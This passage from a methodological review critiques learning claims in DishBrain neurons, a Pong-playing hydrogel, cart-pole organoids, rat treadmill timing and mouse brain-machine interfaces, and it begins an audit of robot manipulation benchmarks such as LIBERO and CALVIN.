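Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen. Their main experiment had five groups.

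| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | Cells that received the ball signal | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | Cells that received the ball signal | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Rest | Neurons that received no signal | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Medium only | Electrical noise on a chip without cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Simulation | Random numbers | 38 | 3 seeds |

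Only the mouse and human neurons improved their average rally length, and by the end both groups had longer rallies than all three controls. Kidney-derived cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve either. The medium-only chips make leaking pulses an unlikely explanation for the improvement, and the rest sessions show that the neurons' spontaneous firing was not enough to produce it.

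The published statistics overstate the evidence for improvement in the human cultures because they treat 138 sessions from only 11 cultures as independent. The t value is 10.44, an average gain of 10.44/√138 = 0.89 standard deviations, and the p-value is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Suppose half of the variation in improvement lay between cultures. With about 12.5 sessions per culture, the variance of the average would be 1 + 11.5 × 0.5 = 6.8 times larger than if the sessions were independent, and t would fall to 10.44/√6.8 = 4.0. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it would be much weaker.

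Improvement over time is also a poor measure of the final level of play. The human cultures started significantly below the medium-only chips and the simulation, so part of their gain only brought them up to the level that noise produces. Comparing the cultures with the controls at the end of the session is more useful, and the result depends on the measure. Human cultures had more rallies of over three hits than the simulation did, but not significantly more than the medium-only chips or the resting neurons. Mouse cultures missed the first ball less often than the simulation or the resting neurons, but not significantly less often than the medium-only chips.

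Kagan and colleagues also checked for two simple policies: moving the paddle a lot and parking it in a corner. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but played no better than the other controls, so movement alone doesn't explain the result. The team argues against parking because they would expect it to produce many long rallies and many immediate misses, but sessions with more long rallies had fewer immediate misses.

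A second experiment tested whether the cells need to receive the consequences of their actions. It had three conditions:

- *Stimulus.* The cells received the usual regular burst after a hit and irregular pulses after a miss, the latter at twice the voltage of the ball signal.
- *Silent.* The cells received no burst after a hit. After a miss, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time as in the first condition, and the ball restarted in a random direction.
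- *No feedback.* This was the team's open-loop condition, in which play simply continued after a miss.

Only the cultures in the stimulus condition improved significantly over time. By the end of a session they outperformed both other groups, and the silent group outperformed the group without feedback. Kagan and colleagues interpret this through the free energy principle, the theory that a system acts to make its inputs more predictable. A miss makes the next input unpredictable, so cells that avoid unpredictability should learn to hit the ball.

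However, the conditions differ in more than feedback. Cultures in the stimulus condition received far more electrical stimulation after a miss, and the ball's path was more predictable in the condition without restarts. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in stimulation and suggest further tests in which stimulation is delayed or decoupled from the game.

A yoked control would decouple feedback from a culture's actions. The experimenter records when one culture receives each type of feedback, then delivers the same pulses at the same times to a second culture that is playing its own game. Both cultures receive the same amount of stimulation, but only the first culture's feedback depends on what it did. If the second improves just as much, the improvement does not come from learning the consequences of actions. Researchers have run a similar test on living mice by giving them rewards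 at random.

Average firing stayed level throughout the sessions (r = −0.01), which counts against a general effect of stimulation. Cultures that fired more tended to play better, so a gradual rise in firing could have gradually raised the score. Stimulation could still have changed the pattern of activity without changing the total amount.

The improvement also did not clearly carry over from one day to the next. Kagan and colleagues write that the cultures appeared to relearn the task in each session, and note that cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory. A temporary response to stimulation that fades after each session would produce the same pattern.

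The best-known dispute about DishBrain concerns its wording. The paper's title describes the neurons as sentient, and the paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists objected to the paper's use of "sentience" and "intelligence", and Kagan and colleagues defended the terms in a reply. The wording determines which claim an auditor has to test, though it doesn't affect the Pong scores. On a broad reading, a material that changes when stimulated and then responds differently could meet the paper's definition.

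### A gel whose score also rose

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a disc of polyacrylamide to Pong. The disc is a water-filled polymer gel that contains charged particles called ions. An electric field moves the ions quickly, but they spread out again much more slowly once the field is off, so the gel retains a trace of where it was recently stimulated.

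The game ran as follows:

1. The software divided the playing area into six regions, each linked to a pair of electrodes. When the ball entered a region, its electrodes applied 20 volts to that part of the gel.
2. Three sensors measured the current through the gel at the top, middle and bottom. More ions at a sensor meant more current.
3. The software fitted a curve, a second-degree polynomial, to the three readings and placed the paddle at its peak.

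Suppose the scaled readings are 0.2 at the bottom, 0.6 in the middle and 0.5 at the top. The peak of the curve lies above the middle sensor by

(0.2 − 0.5) / [2 × (0.2 − 2 × 0.6 + 0.5)] = 0.3

of the distance between sensors. On a playing area 1,000 pixels high, with sensors a third of that height apart, the paddle goes to 500 + 0.3 × 333 = 600 pixels. Because the ball's position determined where ions gathered, this rule tends to send the paddle towards places the ball has visited.

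Over 21 runs, the hit rate in the middle third of the playing area rose from 50% to 60% in about 24 minutes. The often-quoted 10% improvement is this rise of ten percentage points in one region. The average rally grew from 4.3 hits in the early period to 5.1 in the late period, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). If every ball had the same chance h of being hit, the average rally length would be h/(1 − h), so the overall hit rate would have risen from 81% to 84%.

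Strong and colleagues ran three controls. When they cut off the stimulation but kept reading the currents, rallies lasted two hits or fewer. When they sent the ball signal to the wrong electrodes, rallies were also shorter and did not improve significantly. Rearranging the sensor readings made play very poor, and the score fell further over time. They calculated this last result from recorded currents, so the gel was never exposed to the rearranged game.

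A fair comparison with chance must use the same paddle rule as the experiment. Strong and colleagues give 33% as the hit rate of a randomly moving paddle, because the paddle covers a third of the wall. But when they fed random currents into their rule, the paddle went to the very top or bottom 55% of the time, and the ball reached the wall more often near the edges than in the middle. Random currents could therefore produce a hit rate well above 33%. The auditor should measure that rate by simulating the complete game with random currents.

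The gel received no reward or punishment. Strong and colleagues claim that it has a form of memory and that this memory improved its play. They leave the comparison with theories of learning in neurons to future work. They explain that the rule for placing the paddle supplied the goal, and that the score would fall if they kept the rule and changed the goal. A system that learns from consequences should eventually adapt to the new goal.

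Improvement over time is thus not enough to show learning from feedback, even when the improvement depends on accurate information about the game. The gel's score rose because it accumulated a trace of the ball's path, and the designers' chosen rule turned this trace into useful movements. To distinguish learning from a passive trace, an experimenter could swap the decoder's "up" and "down" halfway through a session and continue to give feedback. A learner's score should drop and then recover, while a passive trace would keep sending the paddle the wrong way.

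The DishBrain neurons did not improve when they received the ball signal without feedback about hits and misses, but the gel improved without that feedback. This is evidence that the neurons were doing something other than accumulating a trace of the ball, although differences in the ball's path weaken the comparison.

### Organoids that balance a pole

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained brain organoids on cart-pole, which no fixed sequence of actions can solve. The organoids were small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from mouse stem cells (ScienceAlert, *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem*). The study appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in the journal *Cell Reports* in February 2026.

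The organoid received the pole's angle θ as pulses to two neurons, at frequencies of

f₁ = [7 × (0.15 − sin θ)]² and f₂ = [7 × (0.15 + sin θ)]²

Both frequencies are about 1.1 pulses per second when the pole is upright. When it leans 16° in the positive direction, they are 0.8 and 8.9. (The preprint prints the 7 outside the square, but the formula written that way does not give the frequencies the preprint reports.) The software then read two other neurons and pushed the cart according to the difference between their smoothed firing rates, with a force of up to 10 newtons in either direction.

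An episode ended when the pole passed 16°. If the average of the last five episodes fell below the average of the last twenty, the software could deliver a training signal to neurons that were neither inputs nor outputs. There were three conditions:

- *Null.* The organoid received no training signal.
- *Random.* The software stimulated five randomly chosen training electrodes in sequence, repeating the pattern ten times per second for 0.3 seconds.
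- *Adaptive.* The software stimulated a pair of electrodes instead, and favoured those that had preceded longer episodes.

For the adaptive signal, a reinforcement-learning algorithm kept a value V for each electrode and updated it after every episode:

new V = V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E

R is how long the pole stayed up, and E measures how recently the software used that electrode. E rises by 1 when the software selects the electrode and otherwise shrinks to 0.3 times its previous value after each episode. Suppose ten electrodes all have a value of 15, the software stimulates two of them for the first time, and the next episode lasts 25 seconds. The values of those two rise to 15 + 0.3 × (25 − 15) × 1 = 18, and each one's chance of being drawn first next time rises from 10% to 18/156 = 11.5%.

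### The 20.5-second threshold

Robbins and colleagues simulated different types of controller that acted at random and set their threshold at 20.5 seconds, the 99th percentile of the best type's performance. They grouped episodes into cycles of about 15 minutes, usually with 45 minutes of rest between cycles. A cycle counted as proficient if the 90th percentile of its episode lengths exceeded the threshold, so up to nine in ten episodes in a proficient cycle could fall short of it.

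The table gives the preprint's results. The counts follow from its percentages and numbers of cycles.

| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The preprint's discussion gives the last figure as 45.1%, but no whole number of cycles out of 141 gives that percentage. The published study gives 4.5% for random signals and 46% for adaptive ones. A change of one cycle in each group could account for the differences from the preprint's figures.

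In the experiments that alternated conditions, the adaptive signal was about five times as effective as the random one, at 22.8% against 4.4%. The published pair of figures shows about a tenfold difference, but its 46% comes from experiments that used adaptive training throughout and had no null or random cycles for comparison. The alternating experiments give a fairer comparison because the organoids' performance drifted over several hours, and alternation spreads good and bad periods more evenly among the conditions. A run that happens to begin in a good period could have many proficient cycles in a row.

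Neighbouring cycles are also not independent, because of the drift. Robbins and colleagues tested 16 organoids in 38 experiments but calculated their p-values from individual cycles, much as the DishBrain analysis used individual sessions. An analysis by organoid would show how widely the effect holds.

A score in seconds is hard to compare with other cart-pole results. The game paused for 0.2 or 0.3 seconds at each step while the software read the neurons, and the researchers rescaled all times to 0.3 seconds per step. The threshold is therefore about 68 steps. With Gymnasium's physics, a constant full push topples the pole in 0.17 seconds, less time than a single reading takes, so the organoid's simulation probably ran slower than real time. If each step advanced the simulation by the usual 0.02 seconds, 68 steps would be 1.4 simulated seconds. A good fixed sequence of pushes, which uses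 no feedback, keeps the pole up for about 40 steps from the official starting range. With that step size, the threshold would be clearly above this, but far below Gymnasium's maximum of 500 steps.

### Track limits, electrode choice and rest

Robbins and colleagues removed the track's limits to focus on balance. Without these limits, a controller can hold the pole at a constant lean by accelerating the cart forever. For a lean of 0.1 radians (5.7°), the cart has to accelerate at about 9.8 × 0.1 = 0.98 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, it would pass the usual limit of 2.4 metres after √(2 × 2.4/0.98) = 2.2 simulated seconds, which is about 110 steps of 0.02 seconds and takes 33 seconds of real time for the organoid.

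This matters because the preprint says one proficient organoid settled around an off-centre balancing point, and in another experiment the pole stayed balanced for over 60 seconds in some cycles. On a normal track, some of the longest episodes might have ended when the cart reached the edge. The results support a claim about keeping a pole up, which is narrower than solving standard cart-pole. An auditor could replay the recorded forces in the simulation and count how often the cart would have left the track.

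The researchers also selected the electrodes partly by performance. They first stimulated each neuron to see which others responded, then chose input and output neurons with strong direct connections. If the pole never stayed up for more than 10 seconds during the first cycle, they chose different neurons. This screening was probably lenient. A useless arrangement that exceeded 10 seconds in only 3% of episodes would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.97⁹⁰) of doing so at least once in 90 episodes.

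Choosing strong connections could create a reflex that needs no training. If the neuron that signals a lean to the right directly excites the one that pushes the cart right, the cart moves under the falling pole. The strength of these direct connections accounted for 45% of the variation between experiments in best performance. A simulation that acts at random has no such connections, so it is too weak a baseline for a claim about learning.

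The null condition is a better test for a ready-made reflex, because those organoids had the same selected wiring but received no training signal. Only 2.3% of their cycles were proficient, so such a reflex is unlikely to explain the adaptive result. The first cycle should still be left out of an arrangement's final score if it helped select that arrangement.

It is less clear why the adaptive signal worked better than the random one. The software chose the electrodes differently for each signal, and it stimulated two electrodes for the adaptive signal but five for the random one. Perhaps stimulating two electrodes disrupts the tissue less. To isolate the effect of adaptive choice, an experimenter could compare the adaptive signal with stimulation of randomly chosen pairs, or replay one organoid's sequence of adaptive signals to another.

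The algorithm also learns which pulses precede good episodes, so it might find one that briefly puts the tissue into a useful state, even if the tissue retains nothing. UC Santa Cruz (2026), the team's university, says the software coached the organoids. An experimenter can measure what an organoid has retained by stopping the training signals and continuing to test it. Comparing performance in the next cycle when the algorithm's values are kept and when they are reset would show how much of the skill is stored in the software.

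The organoids' improvement was lost during the 45-minute rests. This is consistent with short-lived changes in how strongly neurons excite each other, and is evidence against a lasting memory of the task. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, Lena Smirnova, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls short-term memory "a very good step" towards the long-term memory that organoids have yet to show.

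An auditor can answer some of these questions without growing new tissue. Robbins (2025) released the experimental data and code under the study's title, including the routines for removing stimulation artefacts. The auditor can use the data and code to check whether the results change when the software discards more of the signal after each pulse.

### When the decoder can learn the game

A trained decoder can itself improve at the task, unlike fixed decoders such as those for Pong and cart-pole. In 2026 a developer connected the shooting game Doom to neurons on the CL1, a commercial device from Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain. The developer warned that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning the part of a neural network that chooses the actions.

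In its simplest form, such a decoder gives each action a score

z = Ws + b

where s is the list of spike counts, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. The game carries out the action with the highest score. If b strongly favours turning and shooting, the decoder will turn and shoot almost regardless of what the neurons do. If the decoder also receives information about the game, it can learn a complete policy of its own.

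Two ablations test whether the neurons contribute to the score. In the zero-spike ablation, the decoder receives zeros in place of the spike counts, so z = b and the simple decoder repeats one action. Removing the constants eliminates that policy. In the random-spike ablation, the decoder receives noise, so its actions vary but are unrelated to the game. If either version scores about as well as the one with neurons, the score isn't evidence that the neurons contribute.

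As with a robot's camera, the auditor should retrain the decoder under each ablation and not just change its input after training.

Both ablations can still miss a shortcut in the encoder. If the encoder is also trained, it may learn to choose the right action and send it through the neurons as a simple code. Removing the neurons would then ruin the score even though they only relayed the decision. To test for this, the auditor replaces the neurons with a relay that repeats each input after a delay with some noise, then retrains the system. If the retrained system plays equally well, the task only requires the neurons to pass on a signal.

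The auditor should also check whether living cells or a simulator produced the spikes in each run, because the same software may accept input from either. The 601 Doom runs from outside the original project are evidence about neurons only if living cells took part. Simulator runs are useful as a baseline because they can show what the encoder and decoder achieve without living cells.

### Controls and what each rules out

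The last column lists what an auditor can rule out if the real system clearly outperforms the control or, in the reversal and rest tests, recovers or keeps its skill.

| Control | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with medium but no cells | DishBrain | The decoder reads stimulation pulses as spikes |
| Cells that are not neurons | DishBrain | Any layer of living cells would produce the score |
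| Random numbers through the same decoder and game | DishBrain, organoids | Luck, or a decoder that favours useful positions |
| Neurons or gel without the game signal | DishBrain, gel | Spontaneous activity produces the score |
| Game signal sent to the wrong electrodes | Gel | Any stimulation would help, whatever it encodes |
| Game signal without feedback or training | DishBrain, organoids | A ready-made reflex or a passive trace of the input |
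| Yoked feedback, copied from another culture | | The amount of stimulation matters, not its link to actions |
| Randomly chosen pairs of training electrodes | | Pairs work better than groups of five, however chosen |
| Fresh test after choosing electrodes | | A lucky choice inflates the score |
| Decoder retrained on zeros or random spikes | Doom, without the retraining specified | The decoder plays by itself |
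| Simple relay in place of the neurons | | The encoder plays and the neurons pass on its decision |
| Decoder reversed halfway, with feedback continuing | | A fixed reflex or passive trace looks like learning |
| Test after rest, with training off and stored values reset | Organoids, rest only | The change is temporary or stored in the software |

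## Tests on whole animals

An animal can earn its reward with any behaviour that triggers the apparatus, even one the experimenter did not intend. Researchers cannot inspect the animal's policy, or erase its memory to retrain it without one of its senses, so they change the task and observe which behaviour stops earning the reward.

The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, which ruled out arithmetic, because a horse that could add would have needed only the question. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner, which showed that the cue was visual. Questioners who knew the answer made a tiny involuntary movement when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw it.

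### Waiting seven seconds on a moving belt

Many experiments reward an animal for acting after a fixed interval, and researchers often read good timing as a sign of an internal clock. Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior*, tested whether rats can time an action without help from their movements and surroundings. They put each rat on a walled treadmill 90 cm long, with a spout for sugar water at the front. When a trial began, the belt carried the rat backwards at 10 cm per second. The rat was supposed to return to the spout after 7 seconds. An infrared beam 10 cm from the spout recorded its return, and the time of the first crossing decided the outcome:

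- *Before 1.5 seconds.* The crossing did not count, which gave the rat time to leave the reward area.
- *From 1.5 to 7 seconds.* The trial was an error. The rat had to keep running for up to 10 more seconds, and longest after the earliest returns.
- *From 7 to 15 seconds.* The rat got a drop of sugar water, which was largest at 7 seconds and shrank to 38% of that size by 15.
- *No crossing by 15 seconds.* The trial ended without a reward.

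The rats did about 130 trials a day, and after about 15 days they reliably returned just after 7 seconds. Video tracking showed that most of them waited at the front for the trial to start, stood almost still while the belt carried them to the rear wall, and ran forward as soon as they reached it. The ride takes up to 7 or 8 seconds, so a rat that starts at the front gets back on time without estimating how long it has waited.

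Of the 54 rats, 40 followed this route. They returned later than the other 14, varied less from trial to trial and got a larger share of trials right (p = 0.01). Among trained rats, about 80% of correct trials began near the front of the belt. Trials that began near the back were almost never correct, because the rat reached the wall too soon.

These comparisons are correlations, and a rat that learns quickly might both find the routine and keep time well. The tracking system also recorded only the position of the rat's body, so the other 14 may have had routines that it missed. Safaie and colleagues therefore trained new rats on versions of the task in which the routine no longer worked.

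### Taking the routine away

| Change to the task | New rats | Why the routine fails | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt speed varies from 5 to 30 cm per second | 10 | The ride lasts a different time in each trial | Still rode back and ran forward |
| Crossings count from the start | 8 | A rat waiting at the spout fails at once | Started just behind the beam and took the same route |
| The wait is 3.5 seconds | 7 | The ride takes too long | Three ran to the rear wall and back, four turned round partway |
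| The belt never moves | 10 | Nothing carries the rat backwards | Varied widely, and did best when they came from the rear wall |

All four groups timed their returns less accurately than the original rats. The new tasks could simply have been harder, so the pattern of errors is better evidence than the drop in accuracy. A ride that lasts 7 seconds at 10 cm per second lasts 14 seconds at the slowest speed and 2.3 at the fastest. Rats using a clock should do about equally well at every speed, or steadily worse as they have to run faster. The rats' chance of returning within a second of the goal peaked sharply at 11.5 cm per second, close to the speed that suits the routine. The robot policies on the conveyor belt, which had learned one typical delay, showed the same kind of peak.

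Safaie and colleagues also tested rats that had already learned the original task. In a single session with varying speeds, 14 of these rats saw their share of correct trials fall by an average of 19 to 27 percentage points (95% interval). The relation between speed and success suggested that they were still riding and running. Seven others had a session in which crossings counted from the start, and they followed exactly the same path as before, although it now failed.

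The 3.5-second wait is the most informative comparison. To compare precision across waits, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the return times by their mean. A standard deviation of 1.4 seconds is 20% of a 7-second wait but 40% of a 3.5-second one. By this measure, the rats with the shorter wait were less precise. Harsher penalties for early returns and no reward for late ones did not make them more precise, so lack of incentive probably doesn't explain the result. Of the seven rats, the three that touched the rear wall had less variable return times than the four that turned round partway.

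Then the researchers kept the 3.5-second wait and doubled the belt's speed to 20 cm per second for six new rats. The ride to the wall now took about as long as the wait. Like the original group, these rats stood still until they reached the wall, and their timing was less variable than at 10 cm per second. The wait was the same at both speeds and the faster belt required more running, so timing most likely improved because the routine had returned.

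A transfer test gave weaker evidence. After weeks on the motionless belt, six rats moved to the original task, with the same 7-second goal. They learned it no faster than rats with no training and developed the same routine. Safaie and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier training had not taught the rats how long 7 seconds is. But rats had performed poorly on the motionless belt, and some had shown no sign of learning, so there may have been little knowledge to transfer.

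### A simulated rat without a clock

Safaie and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents on a simplified treadmill to check what an animal with an internal clock would do. The treadmill had five positions, numbered from 0 at the spout to 4 at the rear wall. At each time step, an agent could stand still and drift back one position, walk at the belt's speed and stay in place, or run and move forward one position. A return to the spout earned a reward only at step 8 or later.

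One group of 15 agents knew only their position and whether they had touched the rear wall in that trial, which makes ten possible states. Another 15 also knew how many steps had passed. Both learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it changes the estimate by

ΔQ(s, a) = 0.1 × [ r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

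where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

The agents without a clock learned the rats' routine. An agent that starts at position 0 drifts for four steps to the wall and runs for four steps back, so it arrives at step 8. An agent that starts at position 2 drifts for two steps and runs for four, so it arrives at step 6 and fails. Trained rats that started too far back made the same mistake. The agents with a clock mostly stayed just behind the beam and entered on time wherever they had started.

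The simulation shows that reward alone can produce the routine in a system that doesn't measure time, but it can't show that rats lack a clock. The agents without a clock still had one bit of memory, which recorded whether they had touched the wall, and they needed it to tell the way out from the way back. The model also applies the same small penalty at every time step, whatever the agent does. A real rat with a good clock might still prefer to stand and then run rather than walk continuously. The experiments with altered tasks are better evidence, because a rat with a good clock could change its route when the old one stopped working.

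### Movements during shorter intervals

Routines of this kind also appear without a treadmill. Safaie and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Kawai and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Continuous video showed that nearly every rat slowly developed its own sequence of movements that filled the gap. One sequence was to press with the left paw, touch the wall above the lever with the right, and press again with the left. A record of lever presses alone would have shown only that the rats had learned the interval.

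In these tasks the animal produces an interval, but movements are also related to how animals judge one. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2014), in *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration*, played three rats and a mouse two tones that were 0.6 to 2.4 seconds apart. The animal had to choose the left port if the gap was longer than 1.5 seconds and the right port if it was shorter. It could move freely between the tones, and an overhead camera tracked its head. Each animal moved in its own way, and so consistently that an average of 62 video frames from different trials was still sharp.

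The researchers then tested whether small differences in these movements predicted the animal's choice across trials with the same gap. For the rats, they used the head's path from half a second before the first tone to half a second after it. The shortest gap was 0.6 seconds, so at the end of this window no rat could know anything about the length of the gap it was judging. The path still predicted which choice the rat tended to make on difficult trials. On the easiest trials, the rats were almost always right whatever the path, so they had not simply chosen a side in advance.

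This result could mean that the rat measures time by its movements, or that an internal clock drives both the movements and the choice. The previous trial might also influence both, though head movements still improved the predictions after Gouvêa and colleagues accounted for that trial's stimulus and outcome. One rat kept its head at the starting port throughout the gap and still judged the intervals. In the videos, it seemed to make small vertical movements, which an overhead camera can't measure.

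### Changing the movements

An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by changing the movements and seeing whether the timing changes too. Strassman, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *A behavioral integration mechanism underlies action timing* with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. They stimulated several cell populations in the brainstem, thalamus and dopamine system of mice trained on a timing task. Some stimulation made the mice perform more actions while they waited, and some made them perform fewer. The time at which the mice stopped shifted accordingly, by an amount consistently related to the change in the number of actions.

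Strassman and colleagues conclude that the actions serve as the pacemaker of an internal clock. For example, a mouse that stops waiting after 20 actions would wait 5 seconds at its normal rate of 4 actions per second. If stimulation raised the rate to 5 per second, it would wait only 4 seconds.

Stimulating neurons could also affect a clock directly, with the extra movements as a side effect. That explanation is less convincing when stimulating different cell populations produces the same relation between actions and timing. Strassman and colleagues also report that dopamine influenced timing only when it changed the actions during the wait. An earlier study, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, found that activating dopamine neurons made mice lick slightly earlier and inhibiting them made mice lick slightly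 later. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of lick times was 7.8 percentage points with activation and 5.1 with inhibition. Both results could be correct if the stimulation in the earlier study also changed what the mice did before they licked.

### Is a bodily routine a shortcut?

The treadmill routine is a valid solution if the claim is that a rat can return to a spout after 7 seconds, although the skill is narrow because it depends on the belt's length and speed. The routine is a shortcut if the claim is that the rat measures 7 seconds internally, because it earns the reward without that ability. If the rat were measuring the interval internally, belt speed and starting position should make little difference to its timing, but they made a large difference in the experiment.

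One objection is that the rats never treated the task as a timing problem, so it could not reveal their ability to keep time. Safaie and colleagues agree that the rats solved it by learning movements. They reply that they were testing the common view that animals can use an internal representation of time to adapt to a fixed delay, and that the rats did not do so even when their routine failed. They add that people also judge durations poorly when they cannot count, aloud or silently. If counting is a legitimate way for a person to time an interval, a sequence of paw movements seems legitimate for a rat.

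Other researchers have found brain activity that behaves like a timer. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, recorded from the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and learning. Activity there changed faster when rats judged an interval as longer than when they judged it as shorter, and a drug that silences neurons made their judgements less sensitive to duration. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* reports that activity in the frontal cortex and striatum of mice builds up before a timed lick and works as an adjustable timer.

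This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because the brain also controls movement routines. Safaie's group had earlier found that silencing the striatum made rats less accurate on a similar treadmill task. Brain activity that tracks elapsed time could instead be tracking the stages of a movement. CNRS's *Rats can estimate their timing accuracy* (2022) reports that rats can estimate the errors in their own timed actions, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because a rat might do so by sensing how its routine had gone.

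A task that forbids movement routines is a better test of an internal clock. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Keeps the Urge to Act in Check* describes one in which mice must stay still until the second of two tones, then judge whether the gap between them was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. If mice do this well, they can't be timing the gap by walking or moving their heads, though they might be tensing a muscle. The result would also apply only to gaps of about 1.5 seconds, and an animal that can time those while still may need a movement routine to time 7 seconds.

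The bodily explanation also covers two different mechanisms. On the treadmill, the rat runs when it reaches the rear wall, so it doesn't have to keep track of anything on the way there. If Strassman and colleagues are right, their mice keep a running count of their own actions, which is an internal quantity even though the body sets its pace. An auditor should therefore state whether "internal clock" means a timer that works without movement or any quantity the animal accumulates. The treadmill results are strong evidence that rats rely on the routine for precise timing over several seconds, but weaker evidence that they have no timer at all. Four of the rats with the 3.5-second wait turned round without touching the wall and still learned to return at roughly the right time, although they may have used their position on the belt as a cue.

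### Giving the reward at random

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and change what earns the reward. *The sensory representation of causally controlled objects* (Clancy and Mrsic-Flogel, 2021) used this method with a brain-machine interface, which turns brain activity directly into the movement of an object. Seven mice, with their heads held still, controlled a cursor on a screen. The software measured activity in two small regions of the cortex and moved the cursor towards a target when the first region was more active than the second. A mouse that held the cursor on the target for 0.3 seconds received soya milk a second later.

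Activity in the two regions fluctuates anyway, so the cursor sometimes reaches the target by chance. The researchers calculated from recordings made before each session that this would happen about 0.3 times per minute. A trained mouse reached the target about 1.3 times per minute. The table lists the three changes they made to find out what sustained the higher rate.

| Change | What moved the cursor | What earned the reward | Mice | Target hits |
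|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Brain activity, as before | Nothing; rewards came at random | 5 | Fell to near chance, recovered on a later day |
| Random cursor | Nothing; its position was random | The same brain activity as before | 3 | Fell to chance |
| Swapped regions | Brain activity, with the regions' roles exchanged | Reaching the target | 7 | Fell, then recovered within minutes |

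In the first test, mice received random rewards at the rate an expert mouse would earn. Hits fell to near chance and recovered once hits earned rewards again, so the mice were producing the brain activity to get the reward. Hits should have continued if drinking, excitement or a steady supply of milk had been producing the activity, or if it had become a habit that the mice repeated regardless of the result.

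The random cursor was a test of whether the mice needed visual feedback. They could still have earned milk without watching the cursor, by repeating the activity they had learned, but they failed to. As with the corrupted sensors in the robot experiments, a false signal may have disrupted the mice more than a missing one would have, so a blank screen would have been a useful further control.

The third test is a contingency reversal, in which the action that used to earn the reward now works against earning it. Clancy and Mrsic-Flogel swapped the two regions in the middle of a session and kept calculating how many hits the mice would have scored under the old rule. That number started near its previous level and then fell as the actual hits rose. The mice had first persisted with their old method and then replaced it, whereas a fixed reflex would have kept failing.

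Fatigue or a full stomach might explain part of the fall in the first test, because the random rewards always followed 30 minutes of ordinary play. A night's rest would then also explain some of the recovery. Hits normally rose during a session, which is some evidence against this explanation. Giving the random rewards first on some days would test it directly.

None of the three tests shows how a mouse produced the activity. Suppose it had learned to tense a shoulder muscle, and that this activated the first region more than the second. The results would be the same, because the mouse would stop tensing when milk came regardless of what it did, might need the cursor to judge how hard to tense, and would try another muscle when the regions were swapped. The researchers found that mice could reach the target without licking, running or moving their eyes, but they did not film the body, and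 they acknowledge that they may have missed subtler movements. The experiment therefore supports the claim that mice learn to control a cursor through activity in chosen brain regions, but not the claim that they do it without moving.

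## Reading the numbers: an audit of five manipulation benchmarks

The best robot policies now score within a few points of 100% on some benchmarks, and new papers often claim progress based on gains of a fraction of a point. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They audited LIBERO and four other benchmarks. In CALVIN, a simulated arm carries out chains of five instructions. SimplerEnv recreates real robot setups in simulation, RoboCasa has kitchen tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 is for two-armed robots. Jiang and colleagues examined whether a probe can reach the top scores, whether the gaps between policies are larger than chance would produce, whether policies have fitted a narrow test, and whether training close to the test can replace skill.

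### A probe that gets a task number

The probe has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It consists of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, and a small network that turns the image features and the arm's joint readings into actions. It has no pretraining on robot data, and it looks up a vector by task number instead of reading the instruction. These vectors start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

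On a fixed set of instructions, a table that stores one vector per task number can do anything a language encoder can. Suppose a policy turns each of ten sentences into a vector and then acts on the vector and the image. If those ten vectors are copied into a table and looked up by number, the new policy behaves identically on all ten tasks, so no test that uses only those sentences can tell it from the original. The policy still needs the task number on LIBERO's Goal suite, where the starting scene does not reveal the task. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that policies with a frozen language encoder often did the wrong task there.

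The table compares the probe's scores with those of a widely cited VLA and the best published result, excluding policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. CALVIN scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five. The letters stand for four table scenes; the training scenes come before "to" and the test scene comes after it.

| Benchmark | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
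| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, D to D | 3.12 | 2.83 | 4.52 |
| CALVIN, ABC to D | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
| CALVIN, ABCD to D | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.80 |
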